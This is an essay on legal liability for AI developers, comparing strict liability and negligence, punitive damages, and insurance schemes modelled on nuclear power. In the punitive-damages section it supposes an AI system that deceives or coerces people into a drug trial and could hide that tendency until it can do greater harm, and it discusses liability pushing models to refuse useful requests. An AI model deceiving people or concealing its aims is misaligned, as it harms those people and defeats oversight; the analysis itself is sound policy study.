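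Users differ from bystanders because they choose whether to use the model. Shavell compares them to people eating in restaurants. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account, so they buy the right number of meals under either rule. If they underestimate the risk, they buy too many meals under negligence. Few people know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, so liability probably matters for users too. But an unhappy user can switch to another chatbot, as Weil points out, while a bystander has no such influence over the developer. The incentive argument for strict liability is therefore strongest when the victim never used the model.

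### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

Suppose the $15 million release also produces $30 million of externalised benefits, perhaps because researchers use the model to find treatments that other companies sell, or because security staff use it to fix widely used software. The release is then worth $25 million to society ($15 million plus $30 million, minus $20 million of harm). Under strict liability, the developer still won't release the model, because it would gain only $15 million and have to pay $20 million.

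| Externalised benefits | Value of the release to society | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$5 million | Goes ahead (wrong) | Stops (right) |
| $3 million | −$2 million | Goes ahead (wrong) | Stops (right) |
| $30 million | +$25 million | Goes ahead (right) | Stops (wrong) |

Strict liability wrongly stops the release once its benefits to outsiders exceed $5 million, the gap between the harm and the developer's profit. But negligence isn't the better rule for every release with benefits above that level, because profits vary. Suppose many releases would each cause $20 million of expected harm and bring outsiders $6 million of benefits. Strict liability wrongly stops those that would earn the developer between $14 million and $20 million, while negligence wrongly allows those that would earn less than $14 million. If profits are spread evenly between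 zero and $20 million, negligence makes more mistakes. Strict liability makes more once the benefits to outsiders exceed $10 million, or half the harm.

This problem arises only from benefits that the developer can't charge for. Shavell explains that strictly liable taxi companies would raise their fares to cover expected accidents, and passengers who valued the ride enough would pay. If $10 million of the $30 million went to customers who would accept a higher price, the developer could earn $25 million and release the model under strict liability. In practice, companies capture only part of what their customers gain. Shavell gives the example of a railway that doesn't know how much each passenger values a trip, so a town may gain more from a new service than the railway earns.

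As part of a general explanation of tort law, Hylton (2008) argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on how far people impose similar risks on one another, and on how far an activity's benefits and risks fall on outsiders. These considerations can conflict for AI. The hospital patient exposes the developer to no comparable risk, which favours strict liability, but if the model brings outsiders more benefit than harm, that favours negligence. *The Domain of Torts* offers a related theory, in which liability rules depend on whether the injurer was seeking a private or a public benefit.

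Both are theories about what courts do, and the cases support them only loosely. In the decisions Boston reviewed, an activity's value to the community seldom mattered. Judges may consider benefits without mentioning them, but that is hard to test.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability rests on the benefits of foundation models that their developers don't capture. He compares these models to computers and the internet, whose makers collected only part of the value they created. The comparison makes large external benefits plausible, but his conclusion depends on how these benefits compare with the harm, which will differ between a medical model and one built to break into networks.

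### Paying for the benefits with subsidies

Shavell accepts that negligence can be better than strict liability alone when an activity has large externalised benefits. He proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy. Suppose each blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so the price of blasting should rise by $4,000. Strict liability raises it by $5,000 and negligence doesn't raise it at all, but strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy raises it by $4,000. In the AI example, a $30 million payment for releasing the model would turn the developer's expected loss of $5 million into a gain of $25 million, which equals the value of the release to society.

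Weil also favours subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, for AI development that benefits outsiders. He argues that a valuable technology can keep growing even if its developers pay for the harm it causes. That holds for AI development as a whole, but developers can still abandon a particular release if its benefits go mostly to other people.

Adding subsidies also removes one of the main advantages of strict liability, which is that nobody has to agree on the risks in advance. To set the right subsidy, officials would have to estimate the benefits of a technology with thousands of uses. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could do this well even for cars.

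His more original objection is that a general subsidy would not affect how a model answers particular requests. Suppose people ask a model a million times a year for a script that tests a network for weaknesses. The answers earn the developer $10,000 and bring other people $100,000 of benefits, but a few users misuse the scripts and cause $30,000 of harm. Society gains $80,000 overall. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm and loses $20,000, so it trains the model to refuse. A grant of $30 million a year wouldn't change that, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered these requests.

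A payment of more than two cents for each answer would solve the problem, but an agency would need to set a different payment for medical questions, chemistry questions and every other kind of request with some risk. Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such a scheme soon. Under negligence, a court could decide that answering was reasonable because the benefits exceeded the harm, so the developer would have no reason to make the model refuse.

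This is a strong reply to the proposal for a general subsidy, but it assumes that the developer must answer everyone or refuse everyone. The developer could also check who is asking. OpenAI already lets users verify their identity to use its models for riskier security work. If such checks cut the harm from $30,000 to $5,000 and cost less than $5,000, the developer could answer under strict liability and make a small profit. Strict liability would then lead to better safeguards rather than more refusals. The checks would help less with medical questions, where the person most at risk may be an honest user.

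Negligence doesn't remove the pressure to refuse either. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, which Ramakrishnan quotes, already warn against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Ramakrishnan acknowledges that juries make mistakes and that even a successful defence is expensive. He suggests that judges could dismiss weak claims early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty. That would protect useful answers, but it would also block some good claims.

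### What happened to vaccines

Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as real-world evidence that liability can suppress useful products. Vaccinated people also protect those around them, who pay nothing for that protection. He thinks liability, including strict products liability, has probably forced some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that protecting manufacturers from liability had "revitalized the vaccine marketplace".

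The history of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough supports the first part of this claim. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), its manufacturers faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

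It is much less clear that *strict* liability was to blame. The second Restatement largely exempted vaccines from strict liability if the manufacturer made them properly and gave adequate warnings, although courts applied the exemption differently. Many families also alleged negligence. Many of the suits claimed that the vaccine had caused permanent brain damage, which later research largely failed to support. A company that faces hundreds of doubtful claims about causation will have high legal costs under either strict liability or negligence.

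In 1986 Congress rescued the vaccine market by creating a programme that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault, funded by a tax on each dose, and by restricting suits against the manufacturers. The vaccine example therefore shows that unpredictable liability can drive a product with large benefits to third parties off the market, but it is weak evidence for negligence over strict liability.

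Ramakrishnan also sees a case for a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but he considers it a radical reform that only a legislature should make.

### Whether to look for dangers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so it matters whether the law encourages them to learn more. Under strict liability, a developer has a reason to test if the results would help it prevent harm that it would otherwise pay for. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $2 million. Testing the model, and fixing the flaw if it is there, has an expected cost of $1.2 million, compared with $5 million in expected liability if the developer does neither.

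If victims can always trace their injuries to the model, a strictly liable developer clearly saves money by testing. But if they can trace only 20% of the harm, a developer that skips the test expects to pay just $1 million, so it saves money by not testing. A negligence rule has the same weakness, and it also requires victims to prove that a careful company would have run the test.

The two rules differ more over dangers that a developer finds but can't fix. Suppose a model will cause $10 million of expected harm even after every reasonable precaution. Victims could trace 20% of that harm to the model without the developer's test records and 60% with them. Under strict liability, keeping the records raises the developer's expected payments from $2 million to $6 million. Under negligence, a developer that acted reasonably in releasing the model owes nothing either way, and the records help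 it prove that it acted reasonably. So although strict liability rewards developers for finding flaws they can fix, it discourages them from documenting flaws they can't.

Ramakrishnan similarly argues that evidence that a model can cause harm hurts a company more under strict liability, because the victim doesn't also have to prove carelessness. He cites Wendy Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, which describes how the rules about proving causation discourage chemical companies from studying their own products. Those rules can also reward a developer for publishing a model's weights, but under negligence the developer must at least consider that a jury could find this riskier kind of release careless.

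But negligence also gives companies reasons to avoid learning about dangers. A test report may show that a company took care, but it may also show that the company knew about a danger and went ahead, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this, because evidence of bad behaviour would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but he thinks that would too greatly weaken the incentive to be careful.

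Strict liability may make it easier for a company to be candid after an accident. OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would matter much less than under a negligence rule, because the company would have to pay for any qualifying harm even if it had responded perfectly. It would still have a reason to hide evidence that its model was responsible.

Ramakrishnan concludes that neither rule reliably makes companies investigate their own models. Regulators can demand tests or data from carmakers and chemical companies, and he wants officials or independent experts to have similar power over AI developers. California's current law does little to correct the incentive to test less, because it lets each company decide how much testing is enough.

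### What comes out in court

Lawsuits also produce information. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, 2022), which Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that negligence does this better than strict liability. To prove carelessness, a plaintiff has to find out what the company knew, which precautions it rejected and why. The answers can hurt the company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan quotes a book reporting that several studies found that this deters companies more than damages do. He also cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's study of car recalls, which found that private plaintiffs' investigations helped start some of them.

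A trial over breach could show the public a great deal about an AI company's testing, but most cases, like *Garcia*, settle first. Shavell expects even more settlements under strict liability, since the two sides no longer have to argue about fault. Claims would then cost less to bring, but courts would examine fewer disputes about a company's conduct.

Under strict liability, punitive damages would still give plaintiffs a reason to look for bad behaviour, but a weaker one when the developer was only slightly careless. Those cases also matter for safety, because other developers could learn from the mistakes.

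### Toxic spills in American states

Most of these predictions come from economic models, and there is little evidence about what strict liability does in practice. One of the few direct tests concerns toxic spills. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst hazardous waste sites. Many states passed similar laws for other sites, but some used strict liability while others relied on negligence. The number of states using strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995.

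Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used these differences as a natural experiment. They counted the spills of several chemicals reported to the federal government in each state and year from 1987 to 1995, then compared the two kinds of state, adjusting for the amount and type of manufacturing.

The results did not show a clear benefit from strict liability. For halogenated solvents, which are used in manufacturing, the liability rule explained no variation in spills beyond what the number and type of factories explained. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms appeared to cause a disproportionate share of the spills in strict liability states. Those states had higher spill rates, which stayed high after they adopted strict liability.

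That pattern could arise even if strict liability works. Suppose one state has 100 spills a year and another has 40. The first adopts strict liability and its spills fall to 80. It still has twice as many as the other, so a simple comparison makes the law look harmful even though it cut spills by a fifth. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and Austin (1997) had already studied why states changed their rules, looking at their industries, wealth, education and politics.

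*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999) examined the severity of spills and accounted for states' choices about whether to adopt strict liability. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt it, and once the analysis allowed for this, the rule appeared to reduce severity. The paper's other statistical methods did not show this effect. A revised version, Austin and Alberini (2001), found that strict liability also reduced the frequency of releases, again only after allowing for the states' choices. The version published in 2002 also reported reductions in frequency and severity that varied with firm size.

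The finding is plausible, but it depends heavily on modeling the states' choices correctly. Alberini and Austin usually couldn't identify the company responsible for a spill, so they inferred the role of small firms from the mix of firms in each state. They also had no data on what companies spent on precautions, and many spill reports left out the quantity released or gave it as zero. Because the federal law applied everywhere throughout the period, they could measure only what the state laws added to it.

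The study is also weak evidence on activity levels, where the two rules differ most in theory. Alberini and Austin adjusted for how much manufacturing each state had and how much hazardous waste it generated. If strict liability led a company to produce less waste, the adjustment would remove some of that effect. A more relevant 1984 study by Opaluch and Grigalunas, which Alberini and Austin describe, found that oil companies' bids for offshore drilling areas reflected the environmental risks they saw there, under a law that made them strictly liable for spills. That suggests companies consider the harm they may have to pay for when deciding whether an activity is worthwhile.

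Alberini and Austin also found signs that companies were moving risky work into smaller firms, which are partly sheltered from liability because they can't pay more than they own.

### How much of this applies to AI

The spill studies give some reason to expect large AI developers to respond to strict liability, because these companies are sophisticated, have a lot to lose, and can change how they test and release models. The studies also suggest that a rule may work less well on small firms that adapt or deploy someone else's model than on the developer that trained it.

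Chemical companies knew much more about how to prevent spills than AI developers know about how to prevent harm from their models. They could inspect tanks, replace valves and train staff, and they had enough accidents to learn which precautions worked. An AI developer may want to prevent a model from breaking into computers and still not know how. Strict liability would then mainly encourage the developer to do more research, delay the release or limit who can use the model. Studies of chemical spills provide little evidence about those responses.

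Harm from an AI system is also harder to trace than a leak from a tank, which has an owner and a location. Tracing is especially hard when the weights are open. Strict liability could therefore deter a factory much more than it deters a developer that publishes open weights.

The studies also measured only pollution. They didn't count useful products that companies stopped making because of the law, so they can't show whether strict liability made people better off overall. This matters more for AI if Ramakrishnan is right about how large its externalised benefits are. A study that counted only injuries would make strict liability look successful even if the rule had stopped a model that would have saved many more people than it hurt.

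The experiment may be hard to repeat with AI. A chemical plant operates under one state's rule, but a developer usually releases the same model across the country. If one state adopted strict liability, the developer might change the model everywhere, and the other states would no longer show what developers do without that rule. Researchers would learn more if developers varied their models or safeguards by state. Even then, researchers would probably have to study common injuries, such as those from bad medical advice, because catastrophes are too rare to show within a few years whether a rule is working.

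## Harm larger than a developer can pay for

A developer worth $5 billion loses the same $5 billion whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. As Weil explains, once a judgment would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The problem is worst for catastrophes, the only harms that the ARCH Act's strict liability covers.

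Ramakrishnan thinks this favours negligence. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The first could do $1 trillion of damage and the second $5 trillion, but the second is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it chooses the second. Under negligence, it might owe nothing if it chose the safer release, so it still has a reason to be careful.

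### Three safety programmes and a $200 billion harm

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples has enough figures to test this argument. A company has $5 billion in assets, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The company can choose one of three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
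| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company's expected cost is the price of the programme plus the probability of the harm multiplied by the $5 billion the company would lose. The loss to society would be the full $200 billion. Under strict liability the company chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would leave society about $1.6 billion better off.

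Now suppose the rule is negligence and courts require the advanced programme. A company that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing if a disaster occurs. Keeping the basic programme would cost $60 million, including expected liability, so the company adopts the advanced one, and the risk is half what it would be under strict liability.

But if courts require the comprehensive programme, obeying costs $200 million and the basic programme still costs $60 million, so the company ignores the standard and chooses the basic programme, as it would under strict liability. Yet the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, because moving up to it from the advanced programme costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. In this example, negligence works better than strict liability only if courts require less care than the Hand formula does.

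These results assume that the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $50 million. Directors who fear bankruptcy more than this implies would spend more on safety under either rule. The results also assume that courts apply the standard without error. If they might err, the company will adopt the advanced programme only if the chance that a jury wrongly finds that it falls short of the standard is below 40%.

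Causation is also a difficulty. The advanced programme would have prevented exactly half of the disasters that happen under the basic one, which falls just short of the usual "more likely than not" standard of proof. If a court applied that standard strictly, the company could keep the basic programme and pay nothing.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would leave more of a company's decisions to businesspeople and programmers. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from ruin, but he says they have no such argument under strict liability. He overstates the difference, because better safeguards also make ruin less likely under strict liability. But the lawyers' advice probably carries more weight when following it could eliminate the company's liability altogether.

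### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would keep strict liability and add punitive damages. Nobody can collect compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so he would make developers pay for that risk when their systems cause smaller, related accidents. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. Some become seriously ill and sue. The system has shown that it is willing to deceive people, and a more patient system might have hidden this until it could do far more harm.

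In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a developer that takes a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a smaller accident like the one in the clinical trial. If courts award $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer expects to pay $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

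Weil gives a formula for each victim's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $1 billion. C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. If the trial has a 10% chance of causing $50 million in injuries to patients, C<sub>T</sub> is $5 million. A patient with a $2 million injury would therefore get $400 million ($1 billion × $2 million / $5 million).

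The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the larger risk. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much the larger risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this injury, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all the injuries. If E<sub>P</sub> for the patient's injury is half of E<sub>A</sub>, her award falls to $200 million.

Weil also suggests that C<sub>T</sub> can be estimated mostly by adding up the harm the system has actually done. This method would undercharge the developer. If C<sub>T</sub> is set at $50 million instead of $5 million, the total award drops to $1 billion, and the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the risk it created.

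Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle to using punitive damages this way. They require malice or recklessness, so courts could not impose them on a careful developer. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far they can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. The $10 billion award in the clinical trial case would be 200 times the patients' losses.

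There is a partial answer in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the million people in Weil's example are outside it. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

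Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects on practical grounds that small accidents that track the larger risk may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates of that risk would vary widely. A developer might then get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety work. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. But experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can differ a thousandfold, and nobody could check whether the average award was right.

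A developer could also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train the trial system to deceive patients only when they would never find out. Weil concedes this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says the formula must therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are related. A jury would have to work out that relationship from expert testimony.

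Punitive damages also depend on near misses being common. The example above has 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, a near miss would have a 0.1% chance of happening, and the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that if near misses are this rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

For human extinction, the damages are too large for a developer to pay even if near misses are common. Weil gives the example of a one in a million chance of extinction. The expected harm is $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive at $10 million each. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the award after one would have to be $800 billion to cover that expected harm, so the developer would go bankrupt before paying for most of the risk.

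Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a February talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). The model's capabilities would then help determine how much insurance money was available to cover its developer's liability.

### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

American nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the industry could owe and required operators to have money ready up to that limit. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065. Compensation comes from three sources in turn:

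- The operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
- Every operator in the country then contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put this layer at about $13 billion, but at the current rate roughly 95 reactors would raise about $15 billion.
- If that runs out, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has to decide how to help the remaining victims.

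An accident that did $100 billion of damage would thus leave more than $84 billion for victims or taxpayers to bear.

For the most serious accidents, operators must waive the defence that they were not at fault, so their liability is strict. Their liability is also exclusive in practice, because their insurance covers suppliers and anyone else who may be liable. The federal regulator has never declared an accident serious enough to trigger this waiver, not even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

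The shared second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the companies it covers, and a separate body to inspect plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how the mutual began requiring its members to join the inspection body and using its findings in setting premiums. When managers at one plant ignored warnings, the inspectors reported the warnings to the owner's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. But a commercial insurer already covered operators' liability before Three Mile Island, and that did not prevent the accident.

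Weil would not copy the cap for AI. He thinks it makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system safe.

### Trout's version for AI

Cristian Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI agents, thinks the nuclear model could work. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or weapon involved, or the target.

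The developer's insurer might have to pay the hospital patient's family, because an attack that shut down one hospital could perhaps have shut down fifty. However, exclusive liability would probably stop the family from suing the hospital, even if it had left its network badly protected.

A liability cap need not make companies more careless, because, as Trout points out, bankruptcy already acts as one. If the law sets the cap well above a company's assets and requires the company to insure up to that amount, more money is at stake than before. The company in Ramakrishnan's example would have to insure against the full $200 billion. If its insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the basic programme would cost the company $2,010 million in total and the comprehensive one $400 million, so it would choose the comprehensive one.

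This requires an insurer that has $200 billion and can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Trout later estimated that a company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially. If $20 billion were at stake in total, the three programmes would cost the company $210 million, $150 million and $220 million, so it would choose the advanced one. Strict liability with realistic insurance would therefore do as well as negligence with the lower standard, without a court having to pick that standard.

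For risks that private insurers can't cover, Trout would make developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. If a run had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion. Weil's punitive damages would cost the same on average, but the developer would pay the fee in advance, with no need for a near miss or a trial. The money could help fund safety research.

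The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To discourage careless or dishonest answers, it would also ask the experts to predict one another's answers, and pay more for answers that turned out more common than the group predicted. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout proposes either ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee or making the reward for honesty very large. Independent experts would also heavily outnumber developers in the survey.

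He criticises the nuclear industry's old indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reward for running it safely. His own fee could have the same fault, since he recommends basing it on training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. A developer with excellent safeguards would get a discount only if the experts also assessed each company's safeguards.

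*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects more broadly that state-backed schemes leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout answers that governments already bear this risk, because they can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A fee at least makes developers contribute beforehand, though it will cover the losses only if the experts estimate them correctly.

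### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout's 2025 article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurers reduce harm only when something already keeps companies from taking enough care and insurers can correct it. He expects them to do the most good with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less with routine injuries to customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

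One of the studies he cites, by Judson Boomhower, looked at oil and gas companies in Texas after the state began requiring insurance. Small companies' environmental records improved, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. This is good evidence that insurance can help when companies would otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy, but frontier AI developers are much richer than small drillers.

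Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown a great deal since. To his surprise, he concluded that a lack of assets was not the industry's main problem. He was more concerned about the race for customers, overconfident founders, and rivals benefiting from any safety research a company pays for.

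His argument rests partly on an intuition that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, the choice between negligence and strict liability may also matter less than the worked example implies. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover. Many more companies would be unable to pay for Ramakrishnan's $200 billion disaster.

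Trout recommends requiring only a few large developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover them all. It could pay for safety research without competing insurers benefiting for free. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because no outsider would then check the developer's work.

### What insurers cover now

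Most insurance for AI harm comes from policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. A general liability policy might pay if an AI system injures someone, and a professional liability policy might pay for its bad advice. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so insurers may be covering risks they haven't priced.

Many insurers are now excluding those risks. Since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and others have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. Existing policies also almost always exclude the failure of critical infrastructure. The hospital patient's death could easily go uninsured, because cyber policies often exclude bodily injury, and general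 liability policies, which cover it, may now exclude AI.

Other insurers sell policies written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were specialising. Munich Re, for example, emphasised models whose performance declines over time, while Armilla emphasised false answers. The study relied mainly on public descriptions rather than the contracts, so it probably overstates what the policies would pay for.

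The largest of these policies pay up to $50 million, enough for five deaths at $10 million each. Insurers are wary of going higher because many customers use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will almost never pay more than about $20 million. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. Leung and colleagues consider the risk of such simultaneous losses the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

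Trout and colleagues, who include employees of insurers and AI developers, think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. For now, a legal requirement to carry $20 billion of insurance would be 400 times the size of the largest AI policy on sale. Unless the law let developers use their own assets or a government scheme instead, it would in effect ban them from releasing models, however careful they were.
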